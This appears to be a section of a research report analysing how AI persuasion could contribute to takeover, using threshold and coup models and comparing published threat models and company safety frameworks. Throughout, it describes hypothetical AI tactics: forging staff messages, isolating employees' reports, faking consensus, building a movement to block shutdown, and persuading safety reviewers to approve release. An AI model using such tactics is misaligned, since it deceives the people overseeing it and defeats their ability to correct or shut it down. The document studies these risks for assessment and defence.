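In Granovetter's basic model, everyone sees everyone else and gives them equal weight. In reality, friends may count for more than strangers. Granovetter gives the example of someone who will join a riot once half the crowd has. With equal weights, that person stays out when 48 of 100 people are rioting. But if 15 of their 20 friends are among the rioters, and each friend counts double, they perceive 52.5 per cent of the crowd as rioting and join. When Granovetter added such friendships to the first crowd, the most common result was a single rioter, because the person with the next-lowest threshold often gave extra weight to friends who had not yet joined.

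Duncan Watts extended this idea in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), where people see only their own contacts and join once a certain fraction of them have. Someone with a threshold of 18 per cent and five contacts joins as soon as one contact (20 per cent) does. With six contacts, one is only 17 per cent, so they wait. People with few contacts therefore join most easily, but they also pass the behaviour on to fewer others.

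If everyone has that threshold and contacts form at random, Watts's model gives the following growth from one early round of joiners to the next.

| Average number of contacts | Size of each new round compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.3 |

A small start can spread widely only if this figure is above 1. If people have too few contacts, the behaviour can't reach many of them, and if they have too many, each person sees mostly people who have not joined. Near the upper limit on contacts, almost every start dies out, but a rare one reaches nearly the whole network. The event that triggers it may look just like many that died out. A forecaster with good data on the network could therefore identify a vulnerable organisation without being able to predict when, or whether, something will trigger a large spread there.

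An AI that relays messages between employees could change which colleagues' actions each employee sees. It could show one person's refusal to follow an order to the entire staff, or hide it from them, without changing anyone's opinion of the order.

### Why revolutions come as a surprise

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide their views while the opposition seems weak. Each critic then sees mostly silence from others, so the government looks unshakeable. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can persuade the boldest critics to speak up. The opposition then looks larger still, more critics speak up, and support for the government may collapse.

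In an interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, Kuran recalled that shortly before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution. Revolutions seem inevitable afterwards because people reveal grievances they had concealed. Kuran's theory predicts that revolutions will surprise forecasters, because people hide the opinions that forecasters would need to know.

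The theory is hard to test for the same reason. People in a calm country may be content or afraid, and after an uprising it is easy to conclude that they were afraid. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure hidden opposition before an uprising, for example with anonymous surveys.

In Kuran's account, opinion change and political change can also occur without each other. An AI could help bring down a government without changing anyone's opinion of it, by making the opposition look bigger. It could also turn millions of people against the government without causing any protest, because they all kept quiet. A survey experiment on attitudes would measure no effect in the first case and a large one in the second.

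### Where 25 per cent and 3.5 per cent come from

Two numbers often appear in discussions of how many people it takes to change a society. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. Members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added planted participants who persistently used a different one.

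In the five groups where the planted participants made up at most 21 per cent of members, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra planted participant was enough to change the outcome from failure to success.

Centola said in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that a minority of 24 per cent has little visible effect, and that its members can't tell how close they are to success. The experiment had no minority between 21 and 25 per cent, so the claim about 24 per cent comes from the researchers' mathematical model. In that model, the tipping point is lower when people remember fewer past encounters.

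Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25 per cent threshold to be universal, and say people can be more resistant to change when they are emotionally committed to existing behaviour. Their participants had little reason to care what a face was called. An employee urged by colleagues to ignore a shutdown order has far more at stake, and might refuse even if most of those colleagues had agreed to ignore it.

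The 3.5 per cent figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns between 1900 and 2006, many of which tried to bring down a government. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) used a version of the data that covers 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns. The forum post *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule* quotes the original claim that no campaign failed after gaining the "active and sustained participation" of 3.5 per cent of the population. Later versions of the claim count participation during a peak event, which is easier to measure but need not be sustained.

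Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the 3.5 per cent figure a descriptive statistic and the rule a tendency. A movement in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014 failed although more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent. Chenoweth adds that organisation, momentum and leadership are probably as important as a movement's size, and often come before it.

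When 3.5 per cent of a population takes part in a movement, many more people probably sympathise with it, as Harvard Kennedy School explains. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) raises the question of what circumstances would allow so many people to protest peacefully. A government that permits such a protest may already be unwilling or unable to suppress it. An AI that brought 3.5 per cent of a population onto the streets by deception would lack much of what made the historical movements succeed.

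The two numbers also measure different things: the share of a small group who never give in, and the share of a country's population who turn out to protest. Granovetter's model explains why no single figure could apply everywhere, since the number of people who must start before everyone eventually joins differs between crowds. It is one in the first crowd, two in the second and 50 in the third.

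### Coups as a coordination problem

In a coup, a few thousand soldiers may decide who governs, and each has to guess what the others will do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that these guesses usually matter more than whether soldiers approve of the coup. Officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting their comrades. Plotters therefore seize radio and television stations and announce that they have already won, which becomes true if enough officers believe it.

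A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer loses L by ending up on the losing side, whichever side that is, and joining a coup they disapprove of costs them d in conscience. They join if they think the probability of success is above

1/2 + d / (2L)

If L is 10 and d is 1, an officer who opposes the coup joins when he thinks its probability of success is above 55 per cent. An officer who favours the coup, with d at −1, joins above 45 per cent. If both initially think the coup has a 40 per cent chance, both stay loyal. Persuading the opponent to favour the coup would not change this, because supporters also stay loyal at 40 per cent. A broadcast that raises both officers' estimates to 60 per cent makes both of them join.

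Approval still matters when it is strong enough. If d is 10, the officer won't join even a coup that is certain to succeed. Singh's evidence includes interviews with participants in coups and coup attempts in Ghana, some of whom may have found it easier to say they followed the others than to admit they supported the plot.

An AI that could imitate a general's voice or control military communications might create the impression of success with very few sincere allies. But the coup's opponents can send signals too. During the Spanish coup attempt of 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose it, and the coup collapsed the next day. Officers who know that AI can fake a broadcast may ignore both sides' announcements and telephone colleagues they trust. That would slow the spread of a false report of success, but could also slow the defence.

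### False signals of consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025 preprint; published in *Science*, 2026) argues that AI could fake public agreement. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue shared goals and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. Unlike older networks of automated accounts that repeat the same message, these agents could each write in their own style and so appear to be independent people.

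The argument starts from the claim that people often adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think. A swarm could spread the same view in communities that have little contact with each other, so that people on opposite sides of politics appear to agree. People might mistake this for independent support and repeat the view themselves. Schroeder and colleagues add that a swarm may move people from sharing a norm to acting on it, and that it could do so from the edges of a social network, where mobilisation often begins.

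Schroeder and colleagues describe these effects as conditional and don't measure them. To support the step from norms to action, they cite the experiment on naming faces, which is very different from an uprising. Their main example of an earlier influence operation also had little reach. In Russia's Twitter campaign of 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the cost and slowness of human operators, but cheaper posts wouldn't necessarily reach a wider audience.

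*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the capabilities of such swarms as still emerging. It considers AI combined with human operators the most plausible near-term threat, because people contribute cultural knowledge and credibility.

Experiments that put AI agents into human groups don't show a simple tipping point. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents repeatedly described the same abstract shape to random partners. The table compares the similarity of their final descriptions with that in an all-human group.

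| AI share of the group | Similarity of final descriptions compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 4% higher |

When AI agents made up 12.5 per cent of the group, they mostly helped people agree on human-style descriptions such as a sitting rabbit. At 75 per cent, the group settled on the AI agents' geometric descriptions. At shares in between, neither side fully adapted to the other. When the researchers told the agents in the one-third condition to stick more firmly to their own wording, agreement fell further, although the agents gained more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. A minority of AI agents that keeps to its own wording may therefore split a group without persuading it.

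*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) reports, as a preliminary finding, that networks of 25 participants ended up less polarised when half the participants were AI systems than when all were human. Neither experiment tested a swarm trying to get people to take a risk.

Fake participants could matter most when a crowd needs only a few more rioters to set off the rest. If an AI adds one convincing fake rioter to Granovetter's second crowd, people see two rioters and everyone eventually joins. The third crowd would need 49 fakes. Exposing the fakes may not stop the riot once enough real people have joined to keep it going. But if people count only rioters they know personally, even a thousand fakes would have no effect. The main unknown is therefore how much weight people give to strangers online when deciding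 whether to do something dangerous.

### How an attempt can set off resistance

People also have thresholds for refusing, so an AI can sometimes prevent a mass refusal by making one person more hesitant, as with the ten technicians told to leave an AI system running. The effect depends on which person the AI persuades. If 100 employees' thresholds for refusing an AI's improper instruction matched those of the first crowd, persuading the most cautious employee would prevent only that person's refusal, because that employee refuses only after the other 99 have.

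Now suppose the employees have the thresholds of the second crowd, so only one of them refuses. To gain more influence, the AI forges a message from an employee with threshold 2, who discovers the forgery and becomes angry enough to refuse alone. Two people now refuse, which is enough for the next person, and eventually all 100 do.

A coup attempt can similarly give its opponents a reason to act and a place to find each other, as one did in Moscow in August 1991. After hardliners announced that they had taken power, Boris Yeltsin denounced them from the top of a tank and crowds gathered to defend the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days.

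Granovetter notes that the arrival of police makes rioting more dangerous, which can deter some people, but may also make joining more attractive to people with certain political beliefs. Some cautious people might also leave once a riot grows so big that they expect reprisals. Their departure can prompt others to leave, which Granovetter calls a reverse bandwagon.

Whether people resist also depends on whether they learn of each other's objections. If 60 employees privately report a suspicious request, each may believe they are the only one. If the total were announced, everyone would learn at the same time that they are not alone. An AI that wants to prevent resistance therefore has an incentive to keep reports separate, and an organisation can make that harder by letting employees contact each other through channels the AI doesn't control.

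### What a modeller would have to measure

To predict whether persuasion would tip a particular institution, a modeller would need much more than an average effect on opinion.

| Quantity | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Each person's threshold for the particular act | The order in which people joined or refused in drills and past disputes |
| Who sees whose actions | Records of meetings, messages and reporting lines |
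| The gap between private and public views | Anonymous surveys alongside what people say openly |
| The weight people give to false signals | Drills with messages from real and invented colleagues |
| The response to a detected attempt | Drills in which staff learn halfway through that someone is manipulating them |

Thresholds from one situation may not apply to another. Granovetter stresses that a person's threshold differs from riot to riot, because it depends on the costs and benefits of each one. Thresholds measured in a drill about expense claims would therefore be a poor guide to thresholds for a shutdown order.

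A study of 23 Korean villages gives some idea of how accurate the measurements must be. Granovetter reports that David Dozier estimated women's thresholds for adopting family planning from data on 18 villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold model predicted worse than ordinary statistical methods when personal characteristics explained less than half the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained slightly more than half. The better result is uncertain because Dozier couldn't have measured some of those characteristics before the women made their decisions.

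Since nobody is likely to know an institution's thresholds exactly, a modeller would have to simulate many plausible distributions, with and without the AI's influence. Suppose Granovetter's first and second crowds and the crowd with 99 people at threshold 50 are equally likely. Without persuasion, the chance that everyone acts is one in three. If persuasion lowers every threshold above 0 by one, the chance rises to two in three. The increase comes entirely from the second crowd, because everyone in the first would have acted anyway and the third would need a much larger reduction in thresholds.

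## How published takeover analyses treat persuasion

Few takeover analyses estimate the quantities that connect persuasion to control, such as thresholds and recruitment yields. Most assume that an AI has reached some level of persuasive skill and then describe what it could do. The analyses differ on how persuasive the AI would be, whom it would have to win over, and whether it could succeed without persuading anyone. Some include a probability, but most describe a scenario and claim only that it could happen.

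### One power among several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI gain control: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Manipulation includes recruiting human supporters, talking gatekeepers into releasing a confined AI, and persuading states to adopt a policy. Bostrom assumes an ability far above the human level but doesn't estimate how many people the AI would have to persuade or how likely it would be to succeed.

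The superpowers can partly replace each other. An AI that needs laboratory work done could persuade people to do it, hack the laboratory's robots, or earn money online and hire help. An AI that is good at improving itself could also acquire the other superpowers later. So someone who doubts that any AI could become a master manipulator would also have to doubt several other abilities to reject Bostrom's conclusion.

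The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is one of the few to have calculated a probability. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he estimates the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the results.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
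| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

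Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises to get about 5 per cent, an estimate he later raised to more than 10 per cent. He gives persuasion no separate probability, but lists it as one example of a task that confers power, alongside scientific research, engineering and military strategy. An AI could therefore satisfy the first premise while being a poor persuader.

Persuasion also affects the fifth premise because it is one way for an AI to gain power. If ruling out persuasion lowered that estimate from 40 to 35 per cent, the total would fall from 5.1 to 4.5 per cent. But Carlsmith's estimates give no reason to choose 35 rather than 20 or 39 per cent, so his total can't show how much of the risk depends on persuasion.

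### Human-level skill in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the research funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He calculated that if human-level AI arrived around 2036, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky deliberately assumes that the copies want to defeat humanity and cooperate with each other, and he gives no probability.

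These copies would need somewhere to run their servers and build weapons without the risk of being switched off. Human allies could rent the property. The AI might recruit them through deception, blackmail or a sincere promise to treat them well once it is in charge. Karnofsky doesn't say how many allies it would need, but a few people could rent a building.

The AI could also do without allies. It might fake a company's records so that its servers appear to be doing ordinary work, or already operate military equipment. One response to Karnofsky suggests a simpler route, noting that governments competing over AI may build guarded research sites with their own power supply. Such a site would make an ideal headquarters, and the AI wouldn't have to persuade anyone to provide it.

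Having many copies also helps less with recruiting than it seems, because contacting more people would lead to more reports to the authorities as well as more recruits. The copies would gain more by spending longer on each person, if that raised the share who agree without raising the share who report them.

### Persuasion that arrives before strategy

An AI might become persuasive before any AI can plan a takeover. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, considers software that helps people persuade others and needs no goals of its own. He expects society's ability to reason together to get worse, but not massively, because he thinks progress will be gradual and defences will improve. Even a small decline could matter, because it would make society worse at noticing and solving problems with AI.

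In a later exchange with readers, Kokotajlo worried most about people using such tools on themselves to become more devoted to an ideology they already hold. He guessed that effects of a few percentage points would change society considerably. One reader doubted that such tools could win people over to a goal as alien as filling the world with paperclips, because it would have to compete with more attractive ideas. Kokotajlo agreed. An AI with strange goals would therefore probably have to attach itself to a cause people already find appealing.

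In 2021, the AI researcher Beth Barnes defined three kinds of persuasive AI and estimated the probability that each would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. The estimates assume about $100 million of effort on top of general progress in AI.

| Kind of AI | What it achieves with about half of people | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
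| Companion | They form an emotional bond over some months, and it influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They rely on its advice when they can't check the answer, and let it filter their news | 30% |

Barnes called these numbers "very made-up", and they concern whether the technology would exist, not whether it would lead to a takeover. She thought persuasion, taken as a separate threat, was roughly a tenth as large as the usual misaligned-AI scenarios. But she also thought large-scale persuasion might feature in about a quarter of those scenarios, and some deception in almost all of them.

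Her definitions are useful because researchers could test them. The highly competent persuader needs to hold someone's trust for only a few days, provided the person returns before the effect wears off. A single conversation whose effect mostly fades within months could therefore start a lasting relationship. The month-long trial that Gausen describes found that people became attached to an AI, which is part of the test for a companion. It didn't measure whether their opinions then moved towards the AI's.

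### Winning over leaders, or replacing the people they lead

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario with Kokotajlo as lead author, assumes much stronger persuasion than his earlier essay. In one of its two endings, a misaligned system called Agent-5 is far better than humans at everything, including persuasion, and is in regular contact with the leaders of an American AI company and the government. They give it more and more responsibility until it controls enough robots and factories to do without people.

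In AI 2027, Agent-5 needs the support of only a small group, and it wins that support only partly by talking. It also gives excellent advice, offers new technology, and can point out that China will take the lead if America slows down. Leaders might expand its role for those reasons even if it were no more eloquent than a good civil servant. AI 2027 gives probabilistic forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities, but it doesn't estimate how likely Agent-5's persuasion is to work.

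Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about people using AI to seize power. It assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, hacking and persuasion, and calls the risk significant without giving a probability. In its central argument, AI makes persuasion less necessary. A coup today requires cooperative soldiers, but a leader with an army of obedient robots would not have to persuade any.

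Forethought describes four ways to get such a force:

- The military builds systems that obey one person above the law.
- Someone at an AI company gives the systems a secret loyalty before the military buys them.
- An attacker with far better hacking ability than anyone else takes control of them.
- A company or official secretly builds a new force with automated factories.

Persuasion could still matter at an earlier stage. Someone has to approve robots that obey one person, and Forethought expects heads of state to push for that approval themselves, helped by fear of a foreign rival. Later, a leader might have to persuade military AI. If it refuses illegal orders, its commander could use another AI to write a justification that makes the coup look legal.

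If the army is still made up of people, AI could help with an ordinary coup. More than 200 such coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel take advice from the same AI system, and a few officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. As in the coups Singh studied, the outcome depends on what each soldier expects the others to do.

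A coup of this kind could turn into a takeover by a misaligned AI if the AI had goals that the plotters didn't know about. Forethought suggests that the coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power from the plotters. In that case, the AI would have to persuade only a leader who already wanted to seize power.

### A movement that protects the AI

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* treats persuasion as essential to takeover. It assumes an AI that can plan far ahead and influence beliefs on a large scale, but runs in only a few data centres and can't seize weapons or infrastructure without a serious risk of being shut down. Such an AI would first build enough public support to make switching it off politically difficult, and only later try to seize physical power.

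The essay argues that if the AI tried to win over the people who run it, the company might split unless the AI persuaded all the important people at nearly the same time. Even then, a government or an alarmed public could intervene, so the AI would want support from as many people as possible.

These supporters wouldn't all have to believe the same thing. In the essay's main example, devoted followers treat the AI's message as a kind of religion, while more sceptical people see it as a metaphor for a profitable partnership between humans and AI. The most cynical conclude that the AI will win anyway, so they had better join it. The essay compares this with historical political movements, which also attracted both believers and opportunists.

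It scores the conditions for this scenario from 0 to 10, where 10 is most favourable to the AI.

| Condition | Current score |
|---|---|
| AI can plan over long periods towards goals of its own | 3 |
| AI can change beliefs and attitudes | 3 |
| Companies tolerate manipulation by their AI | 4 |
| Some groups favour giving AI more control | 6 |
| The wider public favours such groups | 5 |
| Shutting down AI in its present form is unthinkable | 8 |
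| A social movement protects an AI from shutdown | 2 |
| One AI, or very few, has this ability | 2 |

The essay calls the scores highly subjective, and they are not probabilities. Treating them as probabilities and multiplying them would give about 0.03 per cent, but this figure means little because the conditions influence each other. For example, a popular movement would also make companies more tolerant.

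*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* acknowledges that its argument depends on a long period in which AI can influence people but can't yet take power directly. The argument also depends on there being very few such systems, because otherwise another AI might find a quicker route to power. The paper rejects the objection that building a movement is as risky as seizing infrastructure, arguing that people watch for open threats and are less alert to gradual changes in belief. That seems right for a single small step, but a movement large enough to prevent a shutdown would be highly visible and could frighten other people into demanding one.

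### Benchmarks and a quantitative model

TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, describes four takeover scenarios. In one of them, *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, the AI relies on communication, social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) and long-term planning. According to the website, scenarios like this become possible once AI has the listed capabilities. This doesn't mean they become likely, since an AI could have all of those capabilities and still lack the motive or the opportunity.

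The campaign groups PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory run TakeOverBench.com. In their announcement, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, they admit that nobody knows exactly how capable an AI would have to be to take over, and they say that takeover scenarios have received little serious academic attention.

A change to the site in January 2026 shows how arbitrary such a threshold can be. One of its scales measures the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts, in hours of work by a human expert. The site first set 100 per cent at eight hours. It raised this to 40 hours after a reader pointed out that METR, a research organisation that measures this ability, had used that figure as a rough warning level. An AI that can manage four-hour tasks would have dropped from 50 to 10 per cent without becoming less capable.

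The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also avoids setting a level, and it gives no probability that an AI would use persuasion successfully.

EleutherAI, a research group, has built a quantitative model of whether people can keep control of AI development. It divides the AI labour that builds new AI into cooperative work and uncooperative work, which makes later systems harder to oversee. The main inputs are:

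- how well each kind of work reproduces itself in the next generation of AI;
- how often cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems;
- how much misbehaviour developers detect, and how fast they correct it.

None of these represents how well an AI persuades people. Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, about 25 per cent of AI labour ends up uncooperative, well above the 10 per cent that EleutherAI treats as high risk. This share is not a probability of takeover. Either halving the accident rate or making detection and correction three to six times as effective would bring it just below 10 per cent.

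An analyst could add persuasion to the model by lowering the rate of correction. The model predicts that observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, so developers would often get a warning. An AI that convinced them the warning was a false alarm would slow correction. But nobody has measured how often an AI would convince them, so any number for this effect would be a guess.

### The assumptions compared

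The table compares the analyses that specify whom the AI has to influence, along with Carlsmith's estimate. It includes *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, which describes a strategy in which an AI backs many ambitious people and concentrates on those who succeed.

| Analysis | Persuasive skill | Who has to be won over | Number needed | Could the AI use other means? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
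| Bostrom | Far above human | Gatekeepers, helpers, states | Not stated | Yes, such as hacking | None |
| Carlsmith | Not specified | Not specified | Not stated | Yes | About 5% for catastrophe, none for persuasion |
| Karnofsky | Human | People who can provide property, or leaders | Perhaps a few | Yes, such as faking records | None |
| Kokotajlo | Gradually improving tools | The general public | Many | No AI plot to carry out | None |
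| Barnes | From a charismatic partner to a source people trust above all others | Ordinary users | Many | Persuasion is itself the threat | 15–30% for the ability |
| *AI 2027* | Far above human | Leaders of a company and a government | A small group | Partly, through useful technology and fear of rivals | None for persuasion |
| Forethought | Above top experts | Leaders who deploy military AI, or soldiers in an ordinary coup | Possibly no soldiers | Yes, by replacing people with loyal AI | None |
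| *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* | Enough to shift beliefs on a large scale | The general public | As many as possible | Not safely, by assumption | None, only scores |
| *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* | Slightly above human | Ambitious politicians, heads of AI companies | A few who succeed | Yes, and probably faster | None |

The analyses that assume the most persuasive AIs don't require them to persuade the most people. Bostrom's AI and Agent-5 in *AI 2027* are far more persuasive than any human, yet they could take over by persuading only a small number of helpers or leaders. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* involves the largest audience, and its AI is less able to act on its own. Evidence on how AI changes average opinion is therefore most relevant to that model, Kokotajlo's early essay and Barnes's estimates, and much less relevant to *AI 2027*.

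### How two AI companies classify the risk

AI companies also have to decide whether persuasion belongs among their most serious risks. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the capabilities the company tracks for severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

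OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either causes its harm immediately or leaves no feasible way to prevent it. OpenAI states that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but doesn't say which ones it fails. It adds that many of the problems require society-wide solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company will instead rely on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

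Whether persuasion meets the criteria depends on the harm it causes. A campaign that shifts an election by half a point probably doesn't cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it, and voters can reverse the result at the next election. If an AI persuaded officials to give it permanent control, the harm would be severe and irreversible, but no existing test measures how close a model is to being able to do that. A company that considers only measurable risks could therefore leave out the case that matters most for takeover.

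OpenAI also supports technical standards that show where online content came from. These may help against faked videos, but they are unlikely to make an AI's arguments less persuasive. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, prominently labeling a chatbot as AI did not change its persuasive effect.

Fortune (2025) reports that several people praised OpenAI's new framework for its clearer categories, while others criticised the removal of persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but doesn't think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He recalls that the first version set a "Critical" level for persuasion, at which a model could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that goes against their interests.

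Current systems seem far from that level. In the contest with human experts, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, and they only had to change their opinion. But a takeover might require far less than the ability to persuade "almost anyone". An AI that could convince one in ten administrators would fall far short of the old Critical level, but it would still have a good chance of gaining access if any one of 20 administrators could grant it.

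Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The new warning level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe expected harm. Google DeepMind says the addition builds on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that it will keep working to measure the risk.

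Neither decision was mainly about takeover, although the two look like a disagreement about how dangerous persuasion is. OpenAI's explanation concerns political manipulation and influence operations, and DeepMind's new level concerns people who misuse a model. In the same update, DeepMind separately addressed misaligned models that might stop their operators from directing or shutting them down.

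OpenAI hasn't dropped persuasion entirely either. The *Preparedness Framework* lists "Long-range Autonomy" as an area for research and defines that area to include tricking people when a task requires it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* names harmful manipulation as a risk category alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that OpenAI was still using the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, so the company can count manipulation as a serious risk under one framework and leave it out of the other.

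### Whether present effects are a guide to later systems

People who worry about takeover often object that the experiments tested the wrong systems. A chatbot that argues with a stranger for nine minutes is unlike Agent-5 or an AI adviser that has managed a minister's correspondence for years. On this view, small effects today are no reassurance about later systems, just as the weak chess programs of 1970 were no guide to how well later ones would play.

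The trend in the *Levers* experiments supports part of this reply. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 scale points. At that rate, raising the average effect from 9.4 to 50 points would take about 25 tenfold increases, far more than any company could achieve. Increasing model size alone therefore seems unlikely to produce an extraordinarily persuasive AI. But post-training alone produced a 3.5-point difference between two releases of GPT-4o, so the compute trend leaves out an important source of progress. It also leaves out any influence an AI gains by controlling what people read.

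If experiments on current models provide no evidence about a much more capable AI, they can't support a high estimate of its persuasive power either. Anyone who gives this reply needs some other basis for a high estimate.

One possible basis is what people have already achieved. Barnes suggests that AI could be at least as persuasive as the most charismatic humans would be with plenty of time and information about their target. Readers of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* mention Charles Manson, whose followers committed murder, and Daryl Davis, who persuaded members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave. Such cases show that long personal contact can change some people profoundly. They don't show that a persuader can win over a target chosen in advance, because people who resisted Manson didn't join him. One reader points out that Manson used drugs and power games as well as words.

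Another reader doubts that persuasion is comparable to fields such as mathematics, where AI has improved quickly. Evolution may have made humans good at persuading each other, which would leave less room for AI to surpass them. Progress in persuasion could also be slower because it may take months to learn whether a conversation led someone to act, whereas a computer can check a proof at once.

Barnes answers that short-term feedback is cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million pays for 5 million hours, or 30 million ten-minute chats after which people report their opinion. Training on those reports might well produce an AI excellent at winning immediate agreement. But in the petition experiments, the AI versions that changed opinions most weren't the best at getting signatures. Training on reported opinions could therefore improve survey results much more than it improves an AI's ability to get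 people to take risks.

### Whether the scenarios assume unlimited persuasion

Sceptics object that some scenarios call an AI superhuman and then assume it can persuade anyone. *AI 2027* makes Agent-5 better than humans at every task and infers that it can handle officials. But even the best persuader could fail with some people, because the result also depends on the person being persuaded. An official may have firm orders, a suspicious colleague or a strong personal reason to refuse.

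*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues against the sceptics but provides some evidence for them. It notes that religions find it very hard to win converts, partly because adults already hold competing beliefs, and that most of their growth tends to come from other sources, such as high birth rates and military conquest. It counters that a god who actually replies to prayers would be much easier to promote. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much easier.

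The objection is strong against any analysis in which officials give in simply because the AI is intelligent, but much weaker against the others in the table. Karnofsky assumes only human-level skill, and Forethought's robot armies remove the need to persuade soldiers. Even in *AI 2027*, leaders respond to working technology and a real rival. If the sceptics are right about persuasion, these scenarios become somewhat harder for the AI but remain possible.

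An AI with nearly unlimited persuasive power would probably need it least. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* remarks that an AI which had rapidly improved itself would have many other ways to win, and the essay itself expects faster routes than acting through human proxies. Persuasion matters most while AI can influence people but can't yet take control by hacking, building or fighting. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* depends on this period being long, and Barnes's estimates require at least a year between persuasive AI and AI capable of long-term planning. Much of the disagreement about persuasion is therefore about the order in which AI acquires its abilities.

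Another reader asks what an AI would do with power it won during that period, since it would still need people to run the economy. The reply is that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the introduction of robots that can replace human workers, and then take over. The AI's most important targets in that plan would be the people who decide whether a model is safe to release. Companies could already test how easily these people are persuaded by showing safety staff real evidence of a model's misconduct, letting the model argue that it was harmless, and counting how many approve the release.

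## Combining the steps into an estimate, and why modellers disagree

Most takeover scenarios describe what a persuasive AI could do. To find out how much its persuasiveness matters, an analyst has to compare that AI with one that lacks the skill but is otherwise the same. For each route to power, the calculation is

marginal contribution = probability of an attempt × (probability of success with the persuasive capability − probability of success without it)

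If an AI has a 10 per cent chance of attempting a route, and persuasion raises its chance of success from 2 to 5 per cent, persuasion adds 0.3 percentage points to the probability of takeover.

The formula assumes that the AI is equally likely to make the attempt with or without the skill, but an AI that knows it is persuasive might try more often. Suppose the probability of an attempt is 10 per cent if the AI has the skill and 4 per cent if it doesn't. The analyst then has to multiply the probabilities for each case before subtracting, which gives a contribution of 0.42 percentage points (10% × 5% − 4% × 2%).

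In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a similar subtraction for cyberattacks. They first estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, then how much AI adds. They calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that every later step succeeds, and the resulting harm. They also intend the method to cover loss of control and harmful manipulation, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

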